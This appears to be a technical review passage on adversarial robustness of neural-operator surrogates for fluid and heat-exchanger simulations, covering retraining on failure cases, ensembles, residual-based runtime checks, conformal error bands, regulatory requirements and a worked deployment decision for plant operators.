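In their follow-up study on Burgers' equation, Roy and colleagues compared five ways to use 600 simulations. Their best method combines active learning with a denoising layer. Active learning means choosing new training cases where the current model does badly. It starts with 50 solved cases. In each round, differential evolution searches for the smooth bumps that most increase the model's error, the solver computes answers for 20 new inputs, and the model is retrained. At least 30% of the new inputs are ordinary waves, and this share increases if the error on clean inputs rises by more than 10%. The denoising layer compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers, expands them again and blends the result with the original input.

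| Method | Training inputs | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Ordinary waves | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps | 60% with a random bump | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoising only | Ordinary waves | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning only | Chosen in rounds | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and denoising | Chosen in rounds | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The errors under attack are measured against the re-solved solution, so a model can't score well by ignoring the bumps. The gains are large, but their cause is unclear. The first three models trained for 200 passes through the data, while active learning added 100 passes after each of about 28 rounds. If each round continued from the previous weights, the active-learning models processed about eight times as many training examples. The extra training could also explain why their clean error fell so much.

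Roy and colleagues suggest that the denoising layer helped by filtering out high-frequency attacks, but this is probably not the reason, because the bumps are smooth and consist almost entirely of the same wavelengths as the ordinary waves. Removing a bump would also push the prediction toward the answer for the unperturbed input, which is wrong for the perturbed one.

Sun provides better evidence about labels by retraining Fourier neural operators on several kinds of perturbed input and then attacking them again. The table shows how much the attack raised the retrained models' loss, as a percentage of the rise for the unrepaired model.

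| Training inputs and labels | Burgers | Darcy flow |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations, old answers | 467% | 38% |
| Random perturbations, re-solved answers | 87% | 50% |
| Perturbations with the largest model error, re-solved answers | 33% | 18% |

On Burgers' equation, training with old answers made the surrogate almost five times as fragile as it was without repair. On Darcy flow, the old answers did no such harm, perhaps because the perturbations there hardly changed the true solution. A developer can't assume this in advance, so re-solving is safer.

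The result in the last row required gradients through the solver, which take a lot of memory and aren't available in many commercial solvers. A developer without these gradients can search using queries alone and then run the solver on the inputs the search finds, though Sun did not test that combination.

Sun's repairs also had drawbacks. The Darcy model in the last row lost some accuracy on ordinary inputs because it trained only on attacked ones. In a smaller experiment on the Navier–Stokes equations, six rounds of retraining reduced the error on 1,015 of 1,442 test datasets, but not on the other 427.

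The largest gain came from retraining a turbulence surrogate. Dai and colleagues chose 242 states where the surrogate was likely to fail and used a solver to compute the next four frames for each, giving 968 new training frames. The surrogate had reached 132 of these states while running on its own output, 66 came from attacks on it, and the other 44 were perturbed along directions chosen with the solver. Retraining raised the median time to failure from 21 steps to 721, with a range of 705 to 784 across five training seeds. With 984 new frames of ordinary turbulence instead, the surrogate lasted only 47 steps, so the choice of states mattered far more than the amount of new data.

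The retraining states also have to suit the model. A surrogate trained by a different method normally lasted about 89 steps, and reached only 99 after retraining on attacks designed for the original surrogate. A Fourier neural operator retrained on its own set of states improved from 17 steps to 35 but still froze.

The repaired turbulence model had 1.7 times the one-step validation loss of the original, so a buyer who compared only one-step accuracy would have wrongly chosen the original. For the heat exchanger, solving 242 failures would take 8 to 15 days on one machine.

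### Testing the repaired model

The Burgers study used the same search and bump shape to create the training data and to measure the result. Its 0.83% error shows that the model handles bumps about 20 points wide, like those in its training data. A single faulty sensor would produce a spike at one point, and the error doesn't show how the model would handle that. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test against other attacks.

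The new test has to change the shape of the perturbation, for example to narrower bumps, two bumps at once or single-point spikes. Switching to another search method would not be enough, because the search varies only a bump's height and position, and any competent method will find nearly the same worst bump. This criticism applies only partly to the model with just the denoising layer, because it never trained on bumps and still reduced the error under attack to 2.64%.

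A developer can also keep some failures out of the training data to test the repair. Suppose a test finds 90 failures and the developer retrains on 60 of them. If the new model handles all 60 but only 10 of the remaining 30, it has mostly memorized its corrections. If it handles 28 of the 30, the repair probably extends to similar inputs.

The tester should then repeat the whole original test on the new version, including the clean inputs and the fixed faults, and compare the results case by case. An average can improve while individual cases get worse, as Sun's Navier–Stokes results show. The new search should also use a different method from the one that supplied the training data.

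### Would several models protect each other?

In the heat-exchanger study, Roy and colleagues recommend ensembles, which combine the predictions of several differently built models. They argue that perturbations designed for one model rarely broke the others. The table shows the success rates at the 30% threshold. The second column gives the smallest number of perturbations that could produce that row's percentages.

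| Perturbations designed for | Number that fits | On MIMONet | On NOMAD | On POD-DeepONet | On S-DeepONet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| NOMAD | 11 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| POD-DeepONet | 17 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| S-DeepONet | 47 | 2.1% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 83.0% |

Only the S-DeepONet row is good evidence for this argument. A perturbation that broke a model should break it every time on the same input, but the perturbations designed for the other three models mostly failed on those same models. The researchers may have applied them to different clean inputs, or something may have gone wrong when they reapplied them. If a perturbation no longer works on the model it was designed for, its failure on other models isn't evidence that they are resistant to it.

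The study's description of these as single-input perturbations is doubtful. In its comparison with the gradient attack, differential evolution broke 8, 11, 17 and 47 of 50 inputs on the four models when it could change three values. Those numbers match the table's second column exactly, while the single-input results would be 6, 6, 17 and 13. The table therefore probably provides little evidence about single faulty sensors.

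Even if the models have different defects, an ensemble can't correct a false reading that all of them receive. If the flow meter reads 6% too high, four accurate surrogates will all predict the same wrong field. An ensemble is more useful against a defect in one model. If a spike in the heat flux makes S-DeepONet wrong by 40% and the other three are right, the average is wrong by 10%, and the median of the four values at each point is hardly affected. The difference between the models' predictions can also trigger an alarm.

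The study did not test an ensemble, although doing so would take little time. Running all four models takes about 8 milliseconds per query, so a search that makes 18,000 queries to their combined output would take less than two and a half minutes per input. An attacker who knows about the ensemble would search this way, so a buyer should ask for the success rate of this search. The four models were also trained on the same simulations, so they may make the same mistakes.

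### Checks while the surrogate is running

A plant can also check each prediction as it arrives. In *NeuroForge*, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) tested such checks on surrogates that predict the airflow around an airfoil. Their program computes the residual, which measures how far each predicted field is from satisfying the governing equations. Computing it doesn't require the correct answer.

In 200 test cases, a randomly chosen prediction from the worst tenth had a larger residual than one from the rest 87% of the time. Adding a second signal, the spread among five separately trained models, raised this to 90.5%. Discarding the 10% of predictions that looked least reliable on the two signals combined reduced the average error from 0.40% to 0.35%. That is about 91% of the reduction a perfect check would have achieved, compared with 67% using the residual alone.

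The residual also worked on a second dataset of laminar flow around simple shapes, where it ranked the worst tenth correctly 83% to 98% of the time. That is encouraging for the heat exchanger, whose simulated flow is also laminar.

Computing the checks took 1.13 milliseconds, or 0.03% of the 3.8 seconds the pipeline needed for each corrected prediction. For a faster model, such as a heat-exchanger surrogate that takes 2 milliseconds per prediction, a similar check would increase the running time by about half, which is still acceptable. Running five models took about 10 seconds in the airfoil study, so the second signal takes much longer to compute than the first.

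Jabbary and Ghanavati also attach an error band to each prediction using split-conformal calibration. On cases with known answers, they divide each error by the spread among the five models and find the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. For pressure this value was 2.35, so where the models' spread is 2 pascals, the band is ±4.7 pascals. On new cases, the bands contained the correct pressure 91.5% of the time, close to the 90% target.

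This guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the calibration cases. The bands still achieved about 90% coverage when the air speed or the angle of the airfoil changed, but that coverage is not guaranteed, least of all for inputs an attacker has chosen. The guarantee is also an average over all predictions, so the errors outside the band may all occur in the few predictions that matter most.

The residual also misses some errors. Pressure enters it only as differences between points, so it can't detect a predicted pressure that is 500 pascals too high everywhere. A uniform flow satisfies the equations perfectly, even though the airfoil should disturb it. The correct solutions had nonzero residuals because the grid was too coarse and the check left out part of the turbulence model. In 160 of the 200 cases, an overly smooth prediction had a smaller residual than the correct solution. The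 check also skips the cells next to the wall, where errors on an airfoil tend to be largest.

In a plant, the most important error that a check against the equations can miss is a false input. Given the wrong velocity, an accurate surrogate returns a field that satisfies the equations for that velocity, so the check passes. The output monitor in the heat-exchanger study missed single false readings for a similar reason. Only an independent measurement can reveal that the input is false.

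A small residual is also a poor target for automatic repair. When Jabbary and Ghanavati applied their correction network repeatedly, the error fell for the first three rounds while the residual rose about fivefold. A plant can use the residual to flag suspect predictions, but adjusting a prediction to shrink its residual may make it less accurate.

When a check rejects a prediction, the plant needs a fallback. *NeuroForge* has a place for a conventional solver, but none is connected. For the heat exchanger, a plant that made one prediction per minute and rejected 10% of them would need 144 Fluent solutions a day. One machine can produce 16 to 32, and each would arrive at least 45 minutes late. It is more practical to interpolate between stored solutions, or to mark the prediction as unavailable and have operators rely on their instruments. The plant should rehearse the fallback, since operators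 who have used a surrogate for a year may have lost the habit of working without it.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Official documents on AI in plants call for testing and fallback plans, but the main ones do not set a numerical robustness test for a surrogate. In their guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to keep people responsible for decisions, test AI before relying on it, and make sure the plant can run safely when the AI fails. The agencies leave the choice of tests and limits to the owner.

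In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which bases the level of scrutiny a system needs on the consequences of its failure and how much it can do without a person. A surrogate that advises operators would therefore need less evidence than the same surrogate inside a controller. The paper gives general principles but doesn't set a maximum acceptable error.

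The EU AI Act is binding law, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act doesn't define the appropriate level. Providers must also address inputs designed to make a model fail, where appropriate, and must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The high-risk category includes safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, so whether the Act covers a surrogate depends on how it is used. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for this category until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so owners should check the date in the current text.

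The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks but leaves the pass mark to the user. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical limits on how often a whole safety function may fail. At the lowest of its four levels, a function that acts only occasionally may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times that the plant needs it. These limits don't cover the size of the errors that a search may find in a surrogate, so the owner has to choose that limit and defend it.

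### A decision for the heat exchanger

Suppose a plant owner wants to show operators the pressure MIMONet predicts, and an error of 200 pascals would lead the operators to run the pump at the wrong speed. The table lists four possible decisions and the evidence that would support each.

| Decision | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Deploy for advice only | Ordinary errors stay well below 200 pascals, and operators have time to consult another instrument |
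| Restrict the inputs | The surrogate fails only on inputs that the plant's software can exclude |
| Add a check | The remaining dangerous errors come from false readings that a second sensor would reveal |
| Reject | Errors exceed 200 pascals on ordinary inputs, or on realistic perturbed inputs that the solver has confirmed |

The owner should first check the model's errors on clean inputs, because the published figures support opposite decisions. MIMONet's clean pressure error could be about 820 pascals, about 215, or at most about 16, depending on which figure is right and in which units. Either of the first two would justify rejecting the model without a stress test, while the third would be easily small enough. The vendor can settle this by computing the errors in pascals for the 310 held-out runs, and the model passes if they are all well below 200.

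If the model passes, the owner should restrict its inputs. The plant's software can do this by accepting only the inlet velocity, inlet temperature and peak heat flux, checking that each is within the training range, and calculating the 100 heat-flux values from the peak. A false sensor reading then can't create a spike in the profile. This restriction is justified only if the real heater's heat-flux profile is close to half a sine wave, which the owner has to confirm with measurements. Testing every combination of 21 values for each of the three inputs takes 9,261 queries, or about 17 seconds. The owner can then use the available Fluent runs to check the settings where MIMONet disagrees most with the other models.

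A surrogate with only three inputs may not need to be a neural network. Interpolating between the stored solutions could be just as accurate and would be easier to inspect. The owner should leave the held-out runs out of the stored set, compare both methods on those runs, and choose interpolation if there is little difference.

The restriction doesn't protect against a false velocity within the normal range, so the owner should add a second flow meter. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the two meters differ by more than 2%. While the alarm is silent and at least one meter is right, the velocity the surrogate receives is wrong by at most about 2%. The pressure drop would then be wrong by roughly 2% to 4%, and the owner can check whether that is less than 200 pascals. The second meter needs its own wiring and data connection, since an attacker who controls both meters can make them agree. A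 mass-conservation check on the output would take little computing and catch some of the surrogate's own errors, but it would not catch a false velocity.

The owner should not deploy any of the four models on the evidence published so far, mainly because their ordinary errors in pascals are uncertain. If those errors are small, the owner could reasonably use the restricted version with two flow meters for advice. S-DeepONet with all 100 heat-flux values open to change should not run in the plant unless Fluent confirms that the flow responds as strongly to the last few values as the model predicts. If Fluent shows a defect, the vendor can retrain the model on the failure cases that Fluent has solved and submit it for a new test.

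None of this evidence would support using a surrogate to control the pump automatically, because nobody has tested these models in a control loop. Permission to use one to advise operators should specify the exact model version and the sensors that feed it, and should end when either changes. The owner should also decide in advance who can switch the surrogate off and which instruments the operators will use instead.
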